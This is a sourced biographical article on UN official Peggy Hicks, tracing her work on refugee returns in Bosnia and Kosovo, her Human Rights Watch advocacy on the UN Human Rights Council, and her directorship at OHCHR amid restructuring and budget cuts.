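# Peggy Hicks: a career from human rights advocacy to the UN Human Rights Office and AI

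## Law, teaching, and work in Bosnia and Kosovo before 2005

Peggy Hicks is an American-trained human rights lawyer who has been a director at the UN Human Rights Office in Geneva since January 2016. Before that, she taught law, worked for two international missions in the Balkans after the wars of the 1990s, and directed advocacy at Human Rights Watch. Her early work dealt with refugees, property and courts, and she began taking part in debates about AI only late in her career.

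Hicks now works for OHCHR, the Geneva-based office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, whose staff are UN officials. The High Commissioner, currently Volker Türk, heads the office and is the UN's chief human rights official. The Human Rights Council is a separate body of 47 member states that debates human rights, adopts resolutions and asks OHCHR for reports. It also appoints the "special procedures", unpaid independent experts who report on a theme or a country. OHCHR serves as their secretariat.

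### Training and early posts

Hicks studied at the University of Michigan and Columbia Law School, according to the World Economic Forum's *Peggy Hicks*. This official biography shares most of its wording with several others, including *Peggy Lynn Hicks* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and the World Bank's *Peggy Hicks*. The biographies say that she taught human rights and refugee law as a clinical professor at the University of Minnesota's law school, was director of programs at the International Human Rights Law Group, and advised the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights as an expert consultant. They give no dates for anything before 2005 and may not list these posts in the order she held them.

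A clinical professor of law supervises students as they take on real clients. In refugee law, the client is typically a person asking for asylum. Minnesota Law still teaches this way and now has 28 clinics, four of them for immigration cases, according to its *From the Classroom to the Front Lines*. The programme in which Hicks taught may have been much smaller.

The Law Group, later renamed Global Rights, was a non-governmental organisation in Washington that gave legal support and training to human rights advocates in other countries. Hicks oversaw such work as director of programs. She had also worked for a High Commissioner as a consultant before she joined the staff of OHCHR.

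### Bosnia and Herzegovina

The Dayton peace agreement ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1995 and left the country with two largely self-governing entities, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and Republika Srpska. It also created the Office of the High Representative (OHR), an international body that oversees the civilian parts of the agreement. The OHR is unrelated to OHCHR, despite the similar name.

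Hicks's biographies give her title at the OHR as Deputy High Representative for Human Rights, but a press report from the time by Hina, the Croatian news agency, introduced her as head of the OHR's Human Rights Department. She may have held both titles, together or in turn. The OHR's own descriptions of the department and its work name no officials, so they don't confirm either title. The Hina report is undated, but it refers to Alija Izetbegović as president, an office he left in October 2000, so Hicks was at the OHR at some point between the end of 1995 and October 2000.

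Hicks spoke to the press about housing. Thousands of families had left their homes during the war, and other displaced people had often moved into the buildings that survived. For one family to return, the authorities had to move another out, and they had strong political reasons not to. Craig Jennes, deputy head of the Bosnian mission of the OSCE (the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe), recalled that Izetbegović had personally stated that no former soldier of the Bosnian army would be evicted to make room for a returning refugee. Jennes said that the Federation's laws directly obstructed the return of some 10,000 Croats to Sarajevo. Hicks made a narrower, more legal complaint that the Federation authorities were breaking the law by recognising only return claims lodged within a limited period.

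In another Hina report, Jennes said that property rights violations made up 60 to 70 per cent of all complaints to the ombudsmen in both entities. No single agency could deal with these cases. The OSCE monitored human rights, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, handled returns, and the UN mission, UNMIBH, watched over the local police. OHCHR also had staff in the country, and the OHR dealt with laws and institutions. Each had some human rights mandate, and they could easily duplicate or contradict one another's work.

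OHR's *Human Rights Coordination Center (HRCC)* describes how the OHR responded by setting up a Human Rights Coordination Centre in its own building. A Steering Board of senior human rights staff from the five organisations and the Council of Europe oversaw the Centre. The Board met monthly, set common policy and chose each year's priorities. Field staff met in regional working groups in Sarajevo, Mostar, Brčko, Tuzla and Banja Luka. The Centre sent them decisions as written guidelines, for instance on identity cards or the prosecution of local officials, and compiled their information into shared public reports, which every member agency checked before publication. It also tracked Bosnia's progress towards joining the Council of Europe. Seven of the thirteen entry conditions concerned human rights, and the Centre divided these into forty tasks.

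The Centre did all this with a staff of three, one each from the OSCE, OHCHR and the OHR, according to OHR's *Introduction*, an overview of the human rights and rule of law department written in or after 2001. The department also worked on judicial reform, monitored domestic war crimes trials and coordinated the removal of objectionable material from school textbooks. Its property team consisted of two international lawyers and a local assistant.

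OHR's *Human Rights Report December 1998* (1998) records that international police monitors had counted more than 70 return-related incidents in the municipality of Stolac since March, and that an inspection team had gone there to examine how the local police dealt with them. Four of the agencies also jointly condemned the verdict in the retrial of the Zvornik 7, a group of defendants. A joint statement was harder for a local court or minister to ignore than a protest from one office. A month later, in OHR's *Human Rights Priorities for 1999* (1999), the Steering Board put judicial reform first in its plans for the year.

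In its review of 1998, Human Rights Watch, which Hicks later joined, credited the Centre with a major role in reforming the property laws and with pressing for public officials in Stolac, Teslić and Drvar to be held accountable. It also complained that the Centre's findings were not always easy to obtain, which deprived other non-governmental groups of useful material. Several agencies working together were responsible for these achievements and faults, and Hicks's personal share in them is unknown.

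### Kosovo

Her next known field post, in Kosovo, is better documented. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to end a Serbian crackdown on Kosovo's Albanian majority. Serbian forces withdrew, the UN mission UNMIK took over the government of the province, and the NATO-led force KFOR took over its security. Albanians who had fled or been driven out quickly came home. Serbs, Roma and members of other minorities then fled. *Return to Uncertainty* (2002), a report by the conflict research organisation Crisis Group, gives their number as more than 230,000.

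UNMIK set up an Office of Returns and Communities to help displaced people return and to support the minorities who had stayed. The office was new when the OSCE and UNHCR reviewed the position of minorities in the *Ninth Assessment of the Situation of Ethnic Minorities in Kosovo*. In the spring of 2002 its director, Andrew Whitley, took part in a briefing at which UNMIK and UNHCR asked donors for 11.7 million euros. About 3,000 people had said they wanted to return that year.

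Hicks had replaced him by August. UNMIK introduced her as the new director in an undated press release, *PDSRSG Brayshaw visits Klina, Istok municipalities*, which is number 805 in the mission's numbered series. Number 803, Brayshaw's *The Challenge of Ethno-cultural Justice* (2002), came out on 10 August 2002, and in number 809 UNMIK referred to a meeting "yesterday (26 August)", so the release introducing Hicks came out between those dates.

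Charles Brayshaw, the mission's second-in-command, took her to two places in western Kosovo where Serbs were returning. At Osojane, where rebuilding had begun a year earlier, 250 Serbs had come back, 40 of them schoolchildren. Some 60 residents still lived in containers, and they could farm only inside a safety zone of five kilometres by three. Their leaders asked for more houses, a church, a secondary school, jobs and freedom of movement. Hicks urged them to make contact with neighbouring Albanian communities, because the returns would not last otherwise.

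That advice was hard to follow at the other stop, the hilltop village of Bica, which Naegele (2002) visited for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty a few weeks later. Every house there had burned. One returnee said he could move freely only within a radius of 500 metres. In the neighbouring Albanian village of Shtupel, the mayor said that Serbian forces had destroyed 78 of its 137 houses in 1999, killed at least seven residents and abducted four who were still missing. He accused Serbs from Bica of commanding the local police and wanted them to say where the missing were. Residents of Shtupel and Klina held two demonstrations against the returns within a few days. An UNMIK official told Naegele that when a bus came for displaced people who had said they wanted to go home, only half of them got on.

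The Bica project was under way before Hicks took over. The first 15 families had arrived in late July, and on 14 August the body in charge decided to go ahead with the full plan for 42 families in Bica and two nearby villages, despite the neighbours' fears about suspected criminals, according to a United Nations (2002) report to the Security Council. By the following spring the mission was presenting the village as a success. In United Nations' *Serbs Return to Kosovo* (2003), a television script, a Spanish KFOR commander says the local people "are not against the return", which plays down the September protests.

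Besides the security risks, many minority owners could not go home because someone else was living illegally in their house. The OSCE found that the body set up to settle such claims had improved, but that minorities' knowledge of it and physical access to it remained uneven. UNHCR surveys, in an assessment republished by the Belgrade aid organisation IAN, linked much of the harassment to attempts to stop owners from returning or to make those who had stayed sell their property. Returnees also needed jobs, which were scarce for everyone in the province, and schools and clinics they could reach safely.

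By December 2002, Crisis Group reported, only 5,800 of the displaced had returned, about one in forty. It compared two regions with similar numbers of returns. Around Gjilan, in the east, planners had talked to the receiving community and arranged incomes and public services as part of each project. Around Peja, the region that contains Bica, they had paid more attention to numbers, had not talked to the community in this way, and had left services until after people arrived. Crisis Group blamed part of this on politics. Foreign governments and the government in Belgrade both wanted Serb returns for political reasons that gave them little reason to ask whether a particular family was safe. The foreign governments wanted proof that the 1999 intervention had not produced a Kosovo for Albanians only, and Belgrade wanted the returns to support a partition of the territory.

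Hicks's office had by then written a new strategy and changed how it coordinated projects, and Crisis Group judged the changes "largely a step in the right direction". It warned the office against turning returns into a bureaucratic process and told it to stay close to UNHCR and KFOR. The mission's head, Michael Steiner, also said he did not want "to create a new bureaucracy" when he launched a Task Force on Returns with Kosovo's prime minister that autumn, as UNMIK's *Task Force on Returns Launched* records. The Task Force brought together UNMIK, KFOR, UNHCR and Kosovo's provisional government, and at its first meeting it endorsed the office's Strategy for Sustainable Returns for 2003. At its second meeting, according to UNMIK's *Yugoslavia*, the members launched a practical manual on the returns process. The arrangement clearly resembles the one in Bosnia, which also had several agencies,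 a common policy and written guidance for the field, but nothing shows that Hicks carried it over.

The figures did improve. UNMIK counted 2,756 minority returns in 2002, and a British minister told Parliament that these included 966 Serbs, 884 Ashkali or Egyptians, 390 Roma and smaller numbers of Bosniaks and Gorani (Hansard, 2003). Another 294 were Albanians returning to places where they were the minority. Steiner told a visiting Security Council mission that 2002 was the first year in which more members of minorities had come to Kosovo than had left (United Nations, 2002). The gains were fragile even where conditions were best. In October 2003 someone shot a 73-year-old Serb returnee in Gjilan, the region that Crisis Group had held up as the model. UNHCR (2003) said that she had gone back to take possession of her property under a court ruling.

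During riots in March 2004, crowds attacked Serb, Roma and Ashkali communities across Kosovo for several days after people blamed Kosovo Serbs for the drowning of Albanian children. Nineteen people died and more than 900 were injured, according to the Associated Press' *Churches and Homes Destroyed in Latest Attacks* (2004). The UN Secretary-General's report (United Nations, 2004) described an organised campaign led by Albanian extremists. Most of the victims lived in communities that had never left Kosovo, though the attackers also struck a few sites of recent return. Human Rights Watch, which Hicks had not yet joined, concluded in *Failure to Protect* that both UNMIK and KFOR had failed to protect the victims.

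In June, in her fullest remarks from the period, Hicks told reporters that the violence had "destroyed the confidence and the trust" between the two communities and dealt "a devastating blow to our hopes for returns for this year". Her programme was three months behind schedule, and UN and local officials were revising their plans. About 10,000 people had returned since 1999, by the agency's figures, and the riots had displaced another 4,000. Together with Crisis Group's total from December 2002, these figures imply that a few days of violence displaced nearly as many people as had returned in the previous year and a half.

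Some of the work involved helping individual returnees. A returns bulletin from April 2004, also on IAN's site, describes a Serb woman who had just moved back into her flat in Pristina. Returns staff obtained an assurance that the local health centre would treat her equally. After several meetings, they also persuaded the electricity company to reconnect her and waive the illegal occupant's bills.

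Hicks was still in charge of returns when she gave that June interview. By 4 July 2005, when UNMIK signed an agreement on returns with the UN Development Programme and a Kosovo ministry, the office had an acting director, Kilian Kleinschmidt (UNMIK, 2005). Hicks became global advocacy director at Human Rights Watch that same year.

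## Global advocacy at Human Rights Watch, 2005 to 2015

Human Rights Watch investigates abuses and publishes its findings. Its advocates then urge allies, parliaments, UN bodies and others who can to put pressure on the government responsible. Hicks managed the advocacy team and set the direction of its work worldwide, according to her World Bank biography. The organisation also had advocacy directors for the UN and for Geneva, who often spoke to the press on matters within her field. Her own best-documented work concerned the Human Rights Council, which the UN created the year after she arrived.

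### The new Human Rights Council

By 2005 the UN Commission on Human Rights had lost most of its standing. Governments with poor human rights records sought seats on it to shield themselves from criticism, and Libya had recently chaired it. On 15 March 2006 the General Assembly voted by a large majority to replace it with the Human Rights Council. In *United Nations* (2006), Human Rights Watch claimed a "pioneering role" in the reform.

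The General Assembly elects the Council's members, who must "uphold the highest standards" of human rights. It can suspend a member for gross and systematic violations by a two-thirds majority. The Council meets at least three times a year, while the Commission met only once, and a third of the Council's members can call a special session. The Council also examines the record of every UN member state in turn, a procedure called universal periodic review. The United States, Israel, the Marshall Islands and Palau voted against creating the Council. The United States did so because nothing in the rules barred abusive governments from membership, and it then declined to run for a seat.

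In a Human Rights Watch (2006) statement just before the Council's first session, Hicks said it had to be more than "the dysfunctional old commission by another name". Anne Bayefsky, a law professor and senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, thought it had already failed. The two argued for a week in Hicks and Bayefsky's *The U.S. Role in UN Human Rights Reform* (2006), an online debate run by the Council on Foreign Relations. Bayefsky complained that the Council seated abusers, among them China, Cuba, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and that it was selective, having condemned only Israel in its first session and the special session immediately after. The Council faced both complaints for years.

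Hicks answered that the most obvious test for membership, ratification of the core human rights treaties, would have excluded the United States. Reformers had therefore focused on the elections, with some success. Sudan, North Korea and Zimbabwe had not run, and Iran and Venezuela had run and lost. Hicks said that more than three-quarters of the members were considered democracies, while Bayefsky said that Freedom House, a research group, rated 21 of the 47 less than "free". Both figures were accurate, but Hicks was counting members of the Community of Democracies, an association of states with looser standards than Freedom House's.

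Her reply on Israel was weaker. She conceded that the Council should have dealt with violence by Palestinian armed groups, but said its decision to send a fact-finding mission on "the situation as a whole" partly made up for this. Bayefsky quoted the resolution, which put the mission under the Council's expert on the occupied Palestinian territories. That expert, John Dugard, understood his mandate to cover only violations by Israelis.

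A year later, in a signed article published by Human Rights Watch (2007), Hicks wrote that the Council had avoided most crises, dropped its scrutiny of Iran and Uzbekistan, and abolished its expert posts on Belarus and Cuba for political reasons. She put much of the blame on democracies. India, South Africa, Brazil, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and Switzerland had failed to oppose the decision on Iran, apparently trusting that "what happens in Geneva, stays in Geneva". She wanted campaigners to publicise such votes in the countries concerned, and friendly governments to send more staff to Geneva and appoint a senior official to lobby in other capitals.

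Hicks made this case to the US Senate at a July 2007 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The U.N. Human Rights Council* (2007). Kristen Silverberg, an assistant secretary of state, testified that the Council was worse than the Commission. By her count, it had taken 13 actions against Israel and three weak ones on Sudan, and had done nothing on Burma, North Korea or Zimbabwe. Senator Norm Coleman had introduced a bill to end US funding for the Council, roughly $1.5 million a year.

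Hicks accepted most of these facts but explained them differently. In her prepared testimony, *The UN Human Rights Council* (2007), she argued that the United States had lost its moral authority through the Iraq war, Guantánamo and secret prisons, and that the Organization of the Islamic Conference had used the resulting resentment to protect abusive governments. American negotiators had also pushed for a smaller council, which took seats away from the two regions friendliest to human rights. She saw no better alternative to the Council. The General Assembly had the same faults and less time, and because every state belonged to it, members could not vote out the worst abusers. A body made up mostly of rich democracies would condemn abuses more readily but have less influence over the governments committing them.

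She asked the senators to judge resolutions by their effects. The three Darfur resolutions that Silverberg called weak had led to a detailed investigation and a group of experts working on the abuses there. In 2005 the mere prospect of a resolution had helped persuade Nepal to admit UN human rights monitors, and Hicks said the human rights situation there had improved dramatically. She wanted the Council to press Sri Lanka to accept a similar mission.

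Brett Schaefer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that only about 13 of the 47 members regularly backed strong resolutions, and that an American seat would displace another Western state that voted the same way. Hicks said there was a "working majority", since 55 per cent of members ranked as free. Her figure was based on members' type of government, while Schaefer's was based on how they had voted. Her own testimony acknowledged that the human rights supporters had won action on only one country situation, Darfur. Her case therefore depended on whether American membership would change other states' votes, which nobody could know until the United States joined.

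They also disagreed about universal periodic review. Schaefer expected a "milquetoast outcome" from a three-hour session in which the state under review was fully involved. Hicks thought the result would depend on whether countries like the United States took part seriously. She pointed out that the reviewers would receive a ten-page summary of submissions from non-governmental groups, the same length as the one OHCHR prepared from UN information. In her experience, governments facing such reviews often passed laws or released prisoners.

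### Contested elections

Each region has a fixed number of seats on the Council. When a region puts forward only as many candidates as it has seats, they are almost certain to win, whatever their records. Advocates who wanted to keep a government out therefore needed another country from its region to run against it. In 2007, Belarus and Slovenia were the only candidates for two Eastern European seats until Bosnia and Herzegovina entered eight days before the vote. Belarus lost, and Hicks credited its defeat to a few states, including the United States, and a group of non-governmental organisations. Egypt, which she called "another serial abuser", won unopposed the same day.

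The 2008 campaign against Sri Lanka's re-election to the UN Human Rights Council shows how advocates used research. Six candidates were competing for Asia's four seats. In March, Human Rights Watch published a report that held the Sri Lankan government responsible for abducting hundreds of young men. It then joined Sri Lankan and other groups in writing to governments, set up a website and recruited three Nobel peace laureates, Desmond Tutu, Adolfo Pérez Esquivel and Jimmy Carter, as it recounted in *Sri Lanka Blocked from Re-Election to UN Human Rights Council* (2008).

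The Sri Lankan government answered the coalition's first letter with five pages on its planned witness protection, a human rights action plan, visits by UN experts and a presidential commission investigating some of the killings. The coalition wrote to UN members again before the vote. Hicks and representatives of eleven other groups signed the letter, which Human Rights Watch (2008) published. They pointed out that the government had not denied the disappearances, killings and torture. They also noted that the independent panel overseeing its commission had disbanded, saying the government lacked the political will to find the truth. They wrote that Sri Lanka could legitimately run again once it had a record of stopping abuses.

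Sri Lanka received 101 votes, down from 126 in 2006, and lost its seat. The Sunday Times (Sri Lanka), in *Human rights and wrongs* (2008), wrote that anyone listening to the country's ministers would think it had won. Because the vote was secret, we don't know how many states the campaign persuaded, but it gave them a documented reason to vote for another candidate.

In the 2010 election to the UN Human Rights Council, all five regions for the first time offered only as many candidates as they had seats. A coalition that included Human Rights Watch asked five candidates, Angola, Libya, Malaysia, Thailand and Uganda, to improve their records before the vote. Hicks wanted them at least to let the Council's own experts into their countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2010). When all fourteen candidates won, she called the election a "pre-cooked process" in a press release carried in Common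 Dreams' *UN Human Rights Council* (2010). Libya received 155 votes, the fewest of any winner but far above the 97 it needed (United Nations, *Election (13 May 2010)*, 2010).

Susan Rice, the US ambassador to the UN, agreed that states with poor records did not merit membership. But according to Voice of America's *Countries with Questionable Records Elected to Human Rights Council*, she said that the Council's actions mattered more than its membership, and that the United States, which had won a seat in 2009, preferred to reform it from inside. Hicks had made a similar argument to the Senate three years earlier.

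Public pressure did not always make elections more competitive. Iran was one of five candidates for four Asian seats in 2010 until it withdrew that April. In a Human Rights Watch (2010) statement, Hicks welcomed the withdrawal as proof that international pressure worked, but it also ended the contest in Asia and left Malaysia and Thailand without serious opposition. In May 2011 Syria dropped out while its security forces were attacking protesters. Hicks said it did so "rather than face a resounding defeat" (Human Rights Watch, 2011). Only two of the five regions held a real contest later that month, and Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2011) quotes her repeating that the membership standards meant nothing without competition.

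### Sri Lanka in 2009 and Libya in 2011

Sri Lanka never accepted the monitoring mission that Hicks had asked for in 2007. In May 2009 its army defeated the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, and the UN Human Rights Council held a special session a week later. Human Rights Watch wanted an international investigation into abuses during the final fighting. The Council instead welcomed the end of hostilities and condemned the Tigers for attacking civilians and using them as human shields, as JURIST reported in *UN Sri Lanka resolution does not include war crimes investigation* (2009). It also commended the government's care for displaced people. Juliette de Rivero, Human Rights Watch's Geneva advocacy director, said that the Council had not even expressed concern for the hundreds of thousands of people held in government camps (Human Rights Watch, 2009). No comment by Hicks on the session has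 been found.

The response to Libya was much stronger. In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters, and hundreds of deaths were reported. On 24 February, 63 non-governmental organisations petitioned the General Assembly to suspend Libya from the Council. Hicks said that Gaddafi's threat to "cleanse Libya house by house" had ended any claim to a seat, and that the Assembly's own credibility was at stake (Human Rights Watch, 2011). UN Watch, a Geneva group often critical of the Council, had led a similar appeal by 70 organisations three days earlier.

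On 25 February the Council condemned the attacks by consensus, ordered a commission of inquiry and recommended that the Assembly consider suspension. Hicks said that governments should impose sanctions on Gaddafi and his associates, and that the Council's finding of gross and systematic violations should make the suspension vote "almost automatic" (Human Rights Watch, 2011). On 1 March the Assembly suspended Libya, also by consensus, through a resolution that Lebanon led and 72 states sponsored. No state had lost its membership rights in this way before. After Gaddafi's fall, the Council recommended that the Assembly lift the suspension (UN News, *UN Human Rights Council recommends reinstating Libya’s membership*, 2011).

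The petitioners' influence is hard to separate from that of other governments. The Arab League had already barred Libya from its meetings, and the African Union had condemned the violence, so Gaddafi had lost the regional support that usually protected a government in Geneva. Hicks did not treat the vote as a complete success. In a Human Rights Watch (2011) statement on the day of the suspension, she asked why abuses elsewhere went "unchallenged by these same UN institutions" and why Libya had won a seat.

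Hicks gave her fullest answer to the Council's critics that October, before a human rights commission of the US House of Representatives. In *Testimony of Peggy Hicks before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission* (2011), she argued that the Council had always had a "workable majority", despite its reputation as an abusers' club. Moderate states had let the leaders of their regional and political blocs decide their positions, and those leaders opposed action on any country but Israel. Human Rights Watch and thirteen other organisations had been trying to win over moderate governments in the global South. After the United States joined the Council in 2009, its diplomats did the same, working with states such as Brazil, Mexico, Zambia and the Maldives.

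With the United States as a member, the Council had appointed an expert on Iran, the first new post for a single country since its founding, and sent commissions of inquiry to Côte d'Ivoire, Libya and Syria. This supports Hicks's side of the 2007 argument with Schaefer, though American membership was not the only cause, because the Arab uprisings had also changed what many governments would vote for. She admitted that the Council still neglected Zimbabwe and China and treated Israel in a "one-sided manner". The periodic reviews had been uneven in quality, but activists had made good use of them. She urged the United States to remain a member and to accept the same scrutiny of its ally Bahrain, and of its own conduct in Iraq and Afghanistan, that it demanded of others.

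### Surveillance, and the move to the UN

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies. Brazil and Germany, whose leaders had been targets of American spying, proposed a General Assembly resolution on digital privacy. Human Rights Watch and four other organisations urged states to pass it and criticised the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for trying to weaken the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2013). In March 2015 the Human Rights Council agreed unanimously to appoint an independent expert on privacy, whose mandate also covered companies' responsibilities.

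No public statement by Hicks on surveillance or digital privacy is known from these years. The organisation's general counsel, Dinah PoKempner, responded when Edward Snowden said the US National Security Agency had spied on human rights groups. Eileen Donahoe, its director of global affairs, welcomed the UN's new privacy expert in a statement from Human Rights Watch (2015). Donahoe had previously been the US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council, and Hicks had praised her work there in the 2011 testimony. Hicks may have helped direct the privacy campaign as head of advocacy, but her earliest known public work on technology came later.

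Hicks left Human Rights Watch in 2015 and became a director at the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR) in January 2016. No announcement or press comment from the time is known. In 2007 she had warned the US Senate that abusive governments were threatening the independence of the UN Human Rights Council's experts. Her division at OHCHR was responsible for supporting those experts.

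## Director at the UN Human Rights Office since 2016

In January 2016 Hicks became director of OHCHR's Thematic Engagement, Special Procedures and Right to Development Division. The office was already reorganising under the "change initiative" of Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, then High Commissioner. OHCHR (2015) had outlined the initiative to the General Assembly the year before. Hicks has since worked under two more High Commissioners, Michelle Bachelet and Volker Türk.

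### The division and its subjects

Thematic engagement means work on a subject, such as housing or torture, across all countries. The division also provides staff for the special procedures, the Council's independent experts. The right to development, which the General Assembly declared in 1986, is the right of all people to take part in economic, social, cultural and political development and to share in its benefits. MOPAN (2026), a network of governments that assesses international organisations, notes in its review of OHCHR that this right is part of the High Commissioner's mandate.

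OHCHR has three divisions, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, an online reference work. Hicks runs one of them. Another is for field operations, and the third is for the Council and the treaty bodies, the committees that check whether states follow the human rights treaties they have ratified. The directors rank below the High Commissioner and a deputy.

OHCHR's thematic work in the first half of 2025 covered climate change, corruption, the death penalty, drug policy and the conduct of companies, according to its *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2025). The office published guidance on how national laws should define terrorism, helped run an online course on care and support for 500 social workers, and co-organised 20 events at the annual session of the UN's drugs commission. It also convened two bodies on the right to development. OHCHR does not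 say which division did what, and its field offices did much of the work.

The independent experts have an even wider range, with 60 mandates in 2024, 46 on themes and 14 on countries, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025). That year they made 57 visits to 44 states, submitted 181 reports and sent 665 "communications", which are letters to governments, companies and others about alleged abuses or troubling laws. Most become public after 60 days, and those about laws or policies after 48 hours. Just under half of all the letters drew a substantive reply. The experts usually have other jobs, so they rely heavily on OHCHR staff for research, drafting and travel arrangements.

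### What a director can decide

A director manages staff, advises the High Commissioner and speaks for the office in public. In June 2026 OHCHR advertised for two special assistants to the division's director. According to the notice, *Human Rights Officer (Special Assistant)*, they would help with strategic planning, advocacy and guidance on thematic issues, and prepare parts of reports to the General Assembly and the Council. Hicks therefore has some say in how the office approaches a subject and which problems it raises with the High Commissioner.

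Much of the division's work, however, comes from states. The Council adopts a resolution asking OHCHR for a report by a certain session, and staff then collect information, write the report and present it to the Council for debate. In 2023, for example, the Council asked for a report on how best to track trends in civic space, meaning people's freedom to organise, protest and speak out. It was due in June 2024 and reached the Council that September. These reports come out in the name of OHCHR or the High Commissioner. A director can influence their content but cannot refuse the request.

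Hicks also has no authority over the experts' conclusions. The experts work under their own code of conduct, and governments can take complaints about an expert to the Coordination Committee, a small group that the experts choose from among themselves. Of the 70 experts who answered the committee's questions about 2024, 40 had also received outside support, mostly in kind, such as research assistance from their universities.

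Hicks had campaigned openly at Human Rights Watch to keep particular governments off the Council. In her OHCHR role she serves the Council whoever its members are, and UN rules require her to treat them impartially.

### Civic space and reprisals

Hicks sets the office's direction on expanding civic space, among other subjects, according to her World Economic Forum biography. In February 2019 she joined a panel on attacks on journalists that the Geneva correspondents' association held for its 70th anniversary. She said journalists faced "a whole new world of threats" online, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *70th Anniversary of ACANU* (2019).

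Soon after she arrived, Hicks had taken up the issue of reprisals by some governments, which punish people for giving information to the UN or try to frighten them out of doing so. In September 2016, Ghana, Hungary, Ireland and Uruguay held a panel on the problem with the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a non-governmental organisation in Geneva. The invitation lists Hicks as OHCHR's speaker. A year later, she was due to speak alongside Michel Forst, the Council's expert on human rights defenders, and activists from Guatemala, the Philippines and Burundi, at an event that coincided with the Secretary-General's annual report on reprisals. No record of her remarks at either event has been found.

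Several parts of the UN deal with reprisals. The Assistant Secretary-General for Human Rights leads the response, the Secretary-General publishes the cases, and the experts raise some of them directly with governments. In 2024 the experts sent nine communications about reprisals in eight states. Hicks's division supports them in this work. She can press the issue with diplomats, but she cannot penalise a government that retaliates.

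### OHCHR 2.0 and the division's new name

By July 2026 the division had a shorter name, the Thematic and Special Procedures Division. Hicks introduced herself as its director at a session she opened in Geneva on 7 July, according to the United Nations transcript *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*. This is the latest date on which she is known to have held the post. Many biographies still use the old name, but an undated one from the AI Standards Hub uses the new name and says she has directed the division since January 2016.

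No known announcement gives a date or reason for the name change. The Guide to Humanitarian Law still used the old names in an entry updated after Türk took office in October 2022, and the special assistants' vacancy used the new one in June 2026. The field operations division seems to have changed its name too, since its head appeared that June as director of "Global Operations", which suggests a reorganisation of the whole office. Türk began a review of OHCHR's organisation in March 2023, and this appears to have led to the restructuring called OHCHR 2.0. The new name probably also came from the review, but that is an inference.

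The plan caused a public dispute in February 2025. Inter Press Service's *Is the UN's Human Rights Agenda in Jeopardy?* (2025) reported that it would abolish the Special Procedures Branch, the part of Hicks's division that works for the independent experts. Ian Richards, a UN economist and former head of a federation of UN staff unions, said that the branch's staff were essential to the experts. He said that some of the experts' recent work had angered governments and that there was a belief that they "are being penalized for this". He complained that Türk had not agreed to meet the staff union. An unnamed UN source linked the plan to governments' complaints about what the experts had said on Gaza, but the article offered no other evidence of a link.

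OHCHR's spokesperson, Ravina Shamdasani, replied that the office was not abolishing the branch. She said the level of support and the management structure would stay the same, and staff supporting an expert on a given theme would work more closely with OHCHR's own specialists in that area. She added that Türk had discussed the reform with the experts himself and that senior managers had met the Staff Committee. Richards answered that every proposal the union had seen would dissolve the branch. He said managers had briefed staff on decisions already made, but three requests for the formal consultation required by law had produced no result.

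Working more closely with OHCHR's specialists could help the experts. Someone who supports the expert on housing, for instance, could share research with OHCHR's own housing team and avoid duplicating work. But that person could end up answering to managers responsible for OHCHR's position on housing, with which the expert must be free to disagree. Shamdasani's assurance about the management structure, if accurate, addressed this risk. The experts shared some of this concern. They discussed what the reforms meant for their independence at their annual meeting in December 2024, and their Coordination Committee had already raised their autonomy with OHCHR's leaders.

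It is unknown whether the branch survives as a separate unit, but the division kept "special procedures" in its name, and the 2026 vacancy notice listed supporting the experts among the duties. Sweden's ambassador welcomed progress on "OE 2.0" (organisational effectiveness) at a June 2026 meeting transcribed in United Nations' *Launch of the UN Human Rights Report 2025*. Hicks made no known public comment on the plan.

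The union also quarrelled with management over moving staff out of Geneva. Richards and Johnson (2025), in *Why the UN Staff Union Does Not Agree*, put the number of staff at 120 and estimated the cost at $12 million. They doubted Türk's main reason for the move, which was that host governments wanted more OHCHR staff in their countries. MOPAN lists moving staff from Geneva to cheaper locations among the savings the office has identified.

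### The cash shortage

States paid their UN contributions late or not at all, so OHCHR received only 87 per cent of its approved budget in 2024 and 78 per cent in 2025, according to ISHR's *UN financial crisis*, a survey of official figures last updated in March 2026. States then approved a 2026 budget $25.28 million smaller than the previous year's. By 9 February, the office had received only a fifth of that budget and did not know when the next instalment would come.

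The 2026 budget also removed 117 OHCHR posts, about 16.7 per cent. The Secretary-General had proposed cutting 105, and the committee that advises states on the UN budget added the other 12, according to ISHR's *UN80 reform: states endorse slashing of human rights budget*. Nearly all of the posts were already empty because of a hiring freeze, so few people lost their jobs, but the office can no longer fill them. Türk said in June 2026 that OHCHR had already lost 15 per cent of its workforce in 2025, when it ended some 300 contracts.

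The most visible cut for the independent experts was to travel. Each mandate normally allows two country visits a year, but OHCHR limited this to one in both 2025 and 2026. Actual visits probably fell by less than half, because the experts had averaged slightly under one visit per mandate in 2024. They made 22 visits in the first half of 2025, a rate that would put the full-year total about a quarter below that of 2024.

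The working groups, which are panels of five experts, suffered more. Several, including those on arbitrary detention and enforced disappearances, lost a third or more of their sessions. These two groups use their sessions to deal with individual cases. The disappearances group sent 1,198 new cases to governments in 2024, and by October 2025 it had a backlog of about 8,000 cases. It cancelled a visit to South Korea and made no country visits in 2025.

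The shortage also affected the reports and meetings that states had requested. In a letter from OHCHR (2025) to the Council's president that June, Türk listed 13 activities the office could not carry out and five it could carry out only in part. Seventeen of the 18 were thematic, the kind of work Hicks's division does. They included reports on menstrual hygiene, domestic violence and the cyberbullying of older people, and a worldwide consultation on the policing of peaceful protests. Almost everything else would go ahead in reduced form, for example online instead of in person.

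OHCHR later restored a few of these. It held a panel on economic sanctions at lower cost, but without the report that should have followed, and postponed reports on teenage pregnancy and on education against racism until 2026. According to ISHR, it also made large cuts to the extra staff the Council had requested for several subjects, including children's rights, digital technology and the right to development.

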